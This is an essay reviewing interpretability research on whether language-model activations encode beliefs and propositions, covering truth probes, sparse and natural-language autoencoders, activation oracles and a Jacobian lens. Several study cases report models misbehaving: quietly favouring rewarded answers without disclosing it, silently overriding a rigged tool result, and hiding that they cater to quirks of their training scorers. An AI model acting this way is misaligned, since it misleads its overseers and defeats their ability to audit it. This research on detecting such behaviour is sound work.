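A probe with accuracy near 50% may only be guessing, but some probes do worse than guessing on negated sentences. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) derived a direction from affirmative sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and it had a ranking score of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues found the same reversal in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, where probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities almost always ranked false negated sentences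 above true ones.

A probe would behave like this if it had learned to detect whether the city and the country in a sentence belong together. On affirmative sentences, this gives the same results as detecting truth. But the probe would classify "The city of Paris is not in France" as true because the names belong together, and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false because they don't. Such a probe would depend on the model's knowledge of geography, but it would not be tracking truth.

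Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that two directions are involved. Let t_A be the average activation for true affirmative sentences minus the average for false ones, and let t_N be the same difference for negated sentences. They can be rewritten as

t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a polarity direction, which reverses when the sentence contains "not". Multiplying the two together gives

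t_A · t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

When t_P is longer than t_G, the result is negative. A probe along t_A then tends to score false negated sentences higher than true ones. This happened in Vicidomini's small model, where t_A and t_N pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.415). The general direction did much better on the negated sentences, with a ranking score of 0.954.

Poulis and colleagues then measured the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more of the variation than the polarity direction, and probes trained on affirmative sentences also worked on negated ones. The two-dimensional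 account therefore seems to describe a stage at which the model represents which names go together but has not finished computing the effect of "not". A researcher who trained a probe at layer 7 and tested it only on affirmative sentences would have misinterpreted its nearly perfect results.

### What the wording alone predicts

Another worry is that a truth probe merely picks up on wording. If the true sentences in a dataset tend to contain certain words, a probe can succeed without the model judging anything. Garg tested this by training classifiers on counts of short runs of letters and words in Marks and Tegmark's statements. A probe's result then becomes the share of the possible improvement over the floor that it achieves:

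share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg set the ceiling for the truth probes at 1. On the two sets of statements that compare the sizes of numbers, a classifier that used only the wording was right 97% to 99% of the time, so a probe trained and tested on those sets shows very little. On most of the other sets, the wording classifier did hardly better than chance. The best evidence comes from probes trained on one kind of statement and tested on another. After training on the number comparisons, the wording classifier got 49% of statements about Spanish–English translations right, and the published probes got up to 97%. After training on affirmative and negated statements about cities, the classifier got 50% of negated translation statements right, and the probes got 96% to 99%.

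Probes do not always perform better under this method. In the same paper, Garg found that a classifier given only the words of the conversation did about as well as published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's activations.

Wording therefore does not explain how truth probes transfer between topics. But word counts are a weak comparison, because they contain no information about which city is in which country. A probe that detected only whether two names belong together would easily outperform them. The probes' success with negated sentences, after training on both affirmative and negated ones, counts against that interpretation. It is harder to rule out that the probes detect a property such as being widely accepted. As Herrmann and Levinstein observe, researchers need settled facts to label their data, and settled facts are both true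 and accepted. The lesion classifier had a similar problem, since its label could stand for "malignant" or for "the doctors would have said malignant".

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation should meet four standards before anyone treats it as a belief. It can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model partly because some of the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on language models. For example, an experimenter can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose which event would win them a dollar, but a language model has no use for money. Many philosophers would still attribute beliefs based on behaviour alone. The standards are for people who want to find beliefs in the activations.

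*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right where the model ought to have true beliefs. The evidence for this is good on simple facts. Poulis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on single facts about cities, their negations and pairs of facts joined by "and". The probes did much worse on sums with three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". This may not be a failure of accuracy, because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do the sums, and if a model has not worked out the answer by the end of the sentence, there is no judgement for the probe to find.

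*Coherence* requires the verdicts to be consistent with each other. A model that takes a sentence to be true should take its negation to be false, and rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the verdict. The early layers fail badly on negated sentences. In later layers, probes trained on single affirmative facts also handle negations and conjunctions. This is only a small part of coherence. For example, a model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup.

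The evidence is weakest for *uniformity*, which requires the same representation to work across different subjects. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". On similar sentences that listed five cities, its ranking score was 0.57, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. They think the model takes a shortcut with two cities, checking each one instead of counting. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities also changed the best truth direction, which was then almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. Vicidomini found that a single direction did almost as well as a full probe on a set of common facts, with a ranking score of 0.938 compared with 0.989, but much worse on a mixture of two public datasets, where it scored 0.638 and the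 full probe 0.841.

All of these results come from fairly small models, with at most nine billion weights, and larger ones may represent truth more uniformly. Herrmann and Levinstein also say that uniformity matters partly because it is useful to us. A model could represent truth one way for cities and another way for sums. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't train a probe on questions whose answers we know and trust it on questions whose answers we don't, which is the main reason to want a probe.

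*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as it would rely on a belief. Marks and Tegmark's intervention is some evidence of this, but their test only asked the model to label statements as true or false, and beliefs have many other uses. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better, hypothetical test in which a model advises someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start recommending the newspaper.

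Recent work also shows that the direction that best detects truth is not the one that best changes what the model does. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared a whole family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, Σ measures how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, the direction is Δμ. When λ is small, it tilts away from directions in which the activations vary a lot, which makes the two groups easier to separate. Sadeghi and Becker used each direction to classify answers, and also added it to the activations to steer the model towards true answers, keeping side effects on unrelated text equal across directions. They did the same for positive and negative sentiment. Across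 three models and ten layers, directions closer to Δμ worked better for steering in 59 of 60 cases.

Models may still use what the probes detect. But a good probe may combine what the model uses with other features that happen to vary with truth, so researchers can't assume that the most accurate probe identifies what the model relies on. Overall, the evidence supports the view that models have an accurate and fairly coherent representation of truth for simple factual sentences, and that they use it at least when asked to judge such sentences. It doesn't show that activations contain a general record of what a model believes.

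### From a verdict to a proposition

The researcher chooses a sentence, and a truth probe classifies it as true or false. The probe doesn't have to identify the proposition at issue, although doing so is a large part of specifying what a model knows. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to recover the proposition itself in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*.

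Suppose a model reads "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy." A researcher who finds the concepts *Greg*, *Laura*, *Peru* and *Italy* in the activations still doesn't know who lives where. This is the gap between concepts and propositions that Chalmers described. Feng and colleagues' solution relies on an earlier finding that the activation for each name or country is roughly the sum of two parts. One part encodes the word, and the other works like a luggage tag, with one pair of matching tags for Greg and Peru and another for Laura and Italy. Their method has three steps:

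1. Separate probes look for names, countries, occupations and foods at each position in the text. Each returns a value such as "Peru", or nothing.
2. For every country, occupation or food, the method compares its tag with the tags of the names and picks the name that matches best.
3. It puts the two together as a proposition, such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

The model also appears to use the tags when it answers questions. When Feng and colleagues swapped two people's tags and left the rest of the activations alone, the model answered as though the two people had exchanged countries. The swap required changing only about 50 of the 5,120 dimensions.

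Researchers trained probes on a model's activations for simple template texts about two people, each containing six propositions, and tested them on short stories containing the same kind of information. The probes recovered all six propositions for 97% of the template texts, 55% of the stories and 26% of Spanish translations of the stories. Asking the model questions worked better, recovering all six for 93% of the stories and 40% of the translations. The probes were more useful when the model's answers were unreliable. When each story began with "Always answer the opposite", asking questions recovered all six propositions for only 4% of the stories, while the probes still recovered them for 55%. The model's activations evidently still encoded who lived where correctly when its answers were wrong.

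However, the probes can only return propositions from a list that researchers wrote in advance. The list has three predicates (living somewhere, working as something and liking to eat something), and each category has between 14 and 60 possible values. The method infers the predicate from the category instead of reading it from the activations, so any country that it matches with Greg becomes a place where Greg lives. Even if the text said that Greg had left Peru or was afraid of going there, the only available proposition would be that he lives in Peru. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find out how the model represents the relation itself, as well as which words belong together. Even the matching became less clear when a text mentioned three people. Other researchers avoid fixed lists by translating activations into free text, which has its own difficulties.

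Facts that change during a text are a further problem. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which the contents of seven boxes change. In Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the ones above, the activation at the final position did not encode the contents of all the boxes. A model might still work out what is in one box when a question requires it, but then a probe would have no complete description of the scene to read.

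### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Feng and colleagues' probes recovered things that the model had just read. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models also have lasting factual knowledge that they don't express. They needed a measure of knowledge that applies equally to a model's outputs and to its activations, so they defined it by ranking. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and let some method score every answer. The model's knowledge according to that method is

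K = correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all correct–wrong pairs

Two wordings of the correct answer and three wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the method ranks the correct answer higher in five of them, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its activations gives a clearly higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

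Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions that are hard to guess, such as who wrote a book or which label a musician recorded for. For each question they had the model generate 1,000 answers, and they added the correct one if it wasn't among them. They then scored the answers with a linear probe on the model's activations and with output-based methods, which used the probability that the model would produce an answer, or would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. On average the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best output-based method, but the gap varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, a difference they leave unexplained.

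For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Using the probe to choose among the generated answers improved the models' performance by 12%, compared with always taking the most likely next word. The models would have gained a further 40% if they had generated the correct answers that the probe would have picked.

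The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 other questions with labelled answers and gave the output-based methods no such training. Some of the gap may come from what the probe learned about correct answers in general. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the test facts were not in the probe's training data and the questions were hard to guess.

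People are also better at recognising answers than at producing them. Someone who can't remember who wrote a novel may still pick the author from a list, and we would normally say they knew it all along. But that person can then use the name, for instance to look for the author's other books. In the models, a probe built by researchers picked out the answer, and the information had little effect on what the models wrote. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, such information is not yet a belief, however reliably a probe can find it.

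## Can a model's internal states be translated into sentences?

Feng and colleagues' method could return only propositions that researchers had put on a list. Chalmers has a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would use facts about an AI system's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, to produce a running list of the system's propositional attitudes. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

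Chalmers borrows a format for the entries from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined working out the beliefs and desires of a man, Karl, from complete knowledge of him as a physical system. Each entry expresses a proposition as a sentence and records whether Karl believes or desires it, how strongly, and when. Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic for AI, because nobody has complete knowledge of a person's brain, while researchers who have a network's weights can read every number in it and rerun the calculation with changes.

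No log could list all of a system's attitudes, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Paris is in Peru, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most significant attitudes. He would also like the log to link each attitude to the earlier ones that were the system's reasons for it. Even a short log needs to include propositions that nobody supplied in advance and attitudes other than taking something to be true, such as having it as a goal, and a truth probe provides neither.

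### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal code. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few units of the code are active at once. When researchers train one on a language model's activations, it learns to approximate each activation h as a sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each a measures how active its unit is, and nearly all the a's are zero. Chalmers discusses the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024), which analysed Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with about 100 active at any time.

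The training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparseness, regardless of whether a person can understand the units. After training, researchers work out what a unit responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Just under half of the units seemed to respond to something recognisable, although Claude itself generated the interpretations. One responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude's responses kept returning to the bridge. Other units responded to Rwanda, Rosalind Franklin, and just over half of the London boroughs. Researchers call a direction like this a feature.

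Someone could run the autoencoder while Claude works and log the active features at every word. The log would mostly list concepts. It would show that the Golden Gate Bridge had come up, but not what Claude took to be true of it. Order doesn't affect a sum, so the features for *dog*, *bite* and *man* add up to the same total whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog, unless other features encode who does what.

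Giving each proposition its own unit would not solve this, because 10,000 people and 10,000 places already yield 100 million propositions of the form "X lives in Y", about three times as many as the autoencoder has units. Chalmers allows that a few units may correspond to whole propositions, such as one that responds to unsafe code, but he thinks most propositions must come from combining concepts. He suggests pairing sparse autoencoders with something like the matching tags that Feng and colleagues found. That would still leave out the attitudes. For example, a unit that is active when Claude flatters the user could correspond to a goal of flattering, to the concept of flattery, or simply to the fact that Claude is flattering the user, since people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery.

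### From an activation to English and back

In May 2026 a group at Anthropic replaced the autoencoder's code with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models, both adapted from the target, which is the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** receives a fixed prompt in which one activation from the target takes the place of a word. It writes a few short passages about that activation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call an explanation.
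- The **reconstructor** reads only the explanation and produces a list of numbers, its estimate of the original activation.

The training tries to make the estimate as close as possible to the original. If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstructor's estimate, the loss is the squared distance between them, averaged over many activations:

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

To make this number easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

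FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Suppose always guessing h̄ gives an average squared distance of 0.20, and the reconstructor gives 0.05. The FVE is then 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

Untrained copies of the target wrote nonsense when used as verbalizers, because they had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the target's activation at each cut, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer thus learned how to describe activations from guesses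 that Claude Opus 4.5 made by reading the text.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer wrote several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor estimated the activation from each one. Training made the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like those that led to close estimates. The reconstructor trained on the same explanations. A penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it had after the warm start. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

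The loss does not require explanations to be readable or true. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers tested the finished versions for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meanings of the words.

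The method gives unprompted, open-ended descriptions in sentences, but it takes too much computation to produce a running log. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every position becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Each explanation also concerns only one layer at one position.

### Editing the explanation

Because the reconstructor turns text back into activations, researchers can rewrite an explanation and see whether the target model behaves differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Explanations of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had picked its rhyme before starting the second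 line.

To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and the edited explanation through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

The researchers then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the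 planning.

The successful edits show that something at the line break influences the rhyme. But an edit full of the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had a plan. The second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the model's instructions gave a reward for even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Explanations of the model's activations did mention the reward, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the activation at the end of the line of code. Adding the resulting difference in activation at that one position made odd answers much more common, and a random change had less effect. The edited words named no particular number, so the edit cannot have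 worked just by making a word in the answer more likely.

The result is fragile. Whether Opus 4.6 gave even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up on the public version of the model. Even so, this is the closest any of these methods comes to finding a proposition in Chalmers's sense, because when the researchers changed the part of the explanation about even numbers, the model's choice changed in the expected direction.

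### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

The explanation of the line break also included things that were not in the couplet, such as the heading "Foolish poetry!". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations, the word psychologists use for a fluent but false account that someone gives in good faith. To study them, the researchers used claims about the text the target was reading, which anyone can check. They ran the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in each explanation and judge how specific each was and whether the text supported it.

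One of the texts was about Korean historical records. The claims in explanations of such a text can be more or less specific:

- **Theme.** The text concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea for about five centuries.
- **Entity.** The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong.
- **Detail.** The text contains a particular phrase, which the explanation puts in quotation marks.

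The verbalizer's claims about a text's theme matched the text more often than its claims about specific details did. Even its false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For instance, it described one text as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text never mentioned that work, but it was about Korean historical records.

Claims that appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving a specific claim more weight when it recurs. Haiku sometimes misjudged claims, so the results are better evidence of the general pattern than of exact error rates.

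This pattern matters for thought logging because a theme is not much more than a concept. Someone who learns that an activation has to do with Joseon records has learned roughly what they could have learned from a good set of sparse features. A sentence can add details, such as which king did what or which source the text cites, but the explanations are least reliable on those details. The verbalizer always produces sentences, so its output looks equally propositional whether or not the activation supports that much detail.

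With more training, the reconstructions improved but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, and used another language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer, apparently because the explanations became vaguer. For example, one text described an event run by the Korean language programme at Cornell University. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the penalty described an academic event, "likely university setting". Adding the penalty only for a short period at the end of training made the claims more accurate and the explanations only slightly vaguer.

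### Identifying a state and describing it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured only confabulations about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The purpose of the method is to produce claims about what the model is doing with the text, and these are harder to check. The main evidence that training provides for them is that the explanation leads to a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction is no evidence that the claims are true.

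In their example, an explanation says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part helps the reconstructor find the right activation. If that part is enough, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would leave the reconstruction just as good. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it gets credit for moving it closer to the activation, which a false description can also do. An explanation can therefore identify an activation without correctly describing what it does.

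Some evidence from a similar system supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev independently built a verbalizer and reconstructor whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better. Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly confirmed that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

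Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether reconstruction favours true claims by deleting claims one at a time. Removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the trend was noisy. Removing a false claim related to the text also did more harm than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that they would expect these results if reconstruction depends on closeness to the right subject. True claims about a text are usually the closest, but mentioning "*Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" helps reconstruction when the text is about Korean records, even if the text never mentions it. They add that if reconstruction depended on truth, the rate of false claims should have fallen during training.

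Bazzani and Mossing's results similarly show that a better reconstruction can come with a less informative explanation. They tested how well explanations revealed the period in which a book was written, and whether the explanations mentioned a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem that the model had answered without showing its work. Both scores rose early in training and then fell, while the reconstructions kept improving.

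Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not reward faithful explanations, and they treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test in other ways. In one case, Opus 4.6 worked out a sum as 491, then used a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance and was relying on that answer. The researchers then traced which sparse features had contributed to the output and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

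That check supports the hypothesis about the advance calculation. The explanations also mentioned deception at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, since nothing earlier suggested a plan to deceive. Their reading is sensible, but the traced features do not show whether it is correct, because a model that relied on its own sum would show the same features whether it was being deceptive, confident or careless.

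Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model took the user to be a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The explanations were clearly useful, since it is hard to think of a question that would otherwise have led anyone to those examples. But a model trained on them might simply have expected the answer to be in Russian, without representing anything about the user's native language, and the discovery of the examples is consistent with either account.

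Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits changed the model's behaviour, but they credit the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They also think the reward experiment shows less than it seems to. The state the researchers altered might be a belief that even numbers earn a reward, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain answers, and the same edit would push all of these in the same direction.

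I think they are right about the reconstruction score, and right that we cannot tell from one edit which attitude a model has. But more edits could narrow it down. If the altered state is a belief that even numbers bring a penalty, the model should also use it for other purposes, such as advising someone else which number to pick or predicting what another system will do under the same rules. A mere disposition to write odd numbers would not have those effects. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed this kind of test with the umbrella and newspaper example.

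Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the words that identify a state separately from the words that say what it does, and marking the latter as hypotheses until someone has tested them. A researcher could rewrite a description of what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the description. If it does, the researcher can use the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model's activations, as in the rabbit experiment, and check the description against what the model then does.

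### Asking questions about an activation

A verbalizer decides for itself what to mention. In an earlier approach, researchers ask about an activation directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept activations alongside a written question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and to answer in words. Their training used about a million examples of three kinds:

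- Questions about instructions that the target had received, for instance to talk like a pirate.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true or a review is favourable.
- Requests to supply the words that came just before or after the activations.

The first two kinds need answers that somebody already knows, whereas a natural language autoencoder needs only activations after the warm start. An advantage of the oracle is that a researcher can ask it about whatever matters, but it can also use the question to guess the answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activation contains. A verbalizer that mentions Russian without prompting has had no such hint.

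Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often gave wrong answers and answered even when they had little information, because nothing in training taught them to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change scores by about ten percentage points. They also found the oracles' false answers harder to spot than a verbalizer's. For example, one oracle, asked to explain a model's answer about bypassing electronic locks, made up a story about memorable brand names.

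### Does the text already contain the answer?

An oracle that correctly answers that a review is favourable may have decoded the model's assessment from the activation, or it may have recovered the review's words from the activation and classified them independently. Researchers call the second route text inversion, and it would make the procedure an indirect way of reading the review.

The sentences these methods produce may well draw only on information in the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared several such methods with a language model that saw only that text. The text-only model matched or beat the methods on the datasets earlier work had used to test whether they could extract information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full text would also do well on most of their own scored tests.

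A better test uses information that is in the model but not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to play a guessing game, each giving hints about a secret word without saying it. They recorded activations while a model responded to a prompt that did not contain the word, then asked the oracle what the word was. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The oracle had been trained on activations from the original model, before anyone taught that model a secret, so it could not have learned the words in advance. On one of their three tests of secret-keeping, though, giving the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secret is", and letting it continue worked better than the methods that looked inside the model.

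Natural language autoencoders pass similar tests some of the time. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that verbalizers named a concealed word at 14% to 27% of positions, although nobody had retrained them for the secret-keeping models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model and verbalized the difference. The subtraction should cancel much of what both models take from the text, and the method recovered the secret word for most of the secret-keeping models.

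Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether oracles could recover whole facts as well as single words. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, which gave each person a favourite food, sport, board game and so on. They then gave a model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for this person's favourite food. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without the oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The openly available models could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly.

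The oracles could be reading activations well despite the gap. A friend who knows someone's favourite food doesn't necessarily think of it on hearing their name. Similarly, in Chalmers's terms, the model may have something like a lasting belief about Maria Silva's taste in food without making any judgement about it when it reads her name. An accurate log of activations would then omit the food, which would make it a poor guide to what the model knows.

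A model sometimes picks up information from a text but cannot state it when asked, and explanations of its activations can reveal that information. Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and removed any that gave away the author's age, the period or the author's native language. Qwen3-8B then guessed these attributes, either from the text or from explanations of a few of its own activations. It did better with the explanations for nearly every wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better than Qwen with the text alone, so whether an explanation adds anything to the text depends partly on which model reads it.

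An auditing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is harder to interpret. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which said that the programs that score answers during training have odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. The model had learned to cater to these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Explanations of its activations helped an automated investigator find the cause of this behaviour, and sometimes named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's own training text never mentioned it. But the researchers had made the verbalizer from the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information from the Oxford documents. The verbalizer could have produced the name from those weights, with the activation only as a cue. This hardly matters to someone investigating the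 model, since the information was true and useful, but it does matter if the explanation is supposed to report what the model was representing at that moment. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring programs.

If explanations described what a model's states do, they should help predict how the model would behave under different conditions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, which found that several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change in the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Perhaps the activations contain little information of this kind. The result is also what one would expect if Šekrst and Geld are right that the explanations identify states better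 than they describe what the states do.

### What a model is poised to say

Verbalizers and oracles are themselves language models, and they can add content that was not in the activation. The Jacobian lens avoids this by using only the target model itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduced the lens as a way to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

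The method starts from a small change to an activation in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. A table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix records how much each number in the final layer changes for a small change in each number of the activation. The researchers calculated these matrices for a thousand texts and averaged them, which gives one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they calculate

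scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into scores for possible next words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the reading.

Averaging matters because, in any single text, an activation may make a word more likely for reasons peculiar to that text. The average picks out the words the activation would tend to make more likely across many contexts, either immediately or later on. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. Partway through, the lens showed "halfway", and later "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the word the model is about to write.

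The lens gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction of its own at each layer, and usually only a few of these directions are strongly active. The J-space is the set of activations that a small number of them can make up:

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with every c at least zero and k small

where each v is the direction for one word. The limit on k is somewhat arbitrary, so the J-space has no sharp boundary. Most of the features that a model represents lie outside it.

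When the researchers then suppressed this part of the activations, the model could still speak fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning that it had to carry out internally. The things a model is ready to report therefore seem to matter for working through a problem in several steps, while much of its ordinary competence does not depend on them. A log of only J-space contents would leave out most of what goes into writing a grammatical sentence, much as a person's account of their thoughts would.

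A training experiment supports the idea that models use these contents. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the lens. When the researchers removed those representations, most of the improvement disappeared. This result meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use better than a probe that only finds information, although the researchers removed representations of concepts, not of particular propositions.

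The lens returns words, not sentences, and its basic form can return only words that are single items in the model's vocabulary. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Those words are a good reason to investigate, but they could also appear in a model that had detected someone else's trick.

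## Is there one correct account of what a model believes?

A lens reading such as "trick" fits more than one account of what a model is doing. Here, a further test might show which account is right. Philosophers have long asked whether further tests could always settle such questions, or whether two accounts of what someone believes might both fit all the facts.

### Radical interpretation

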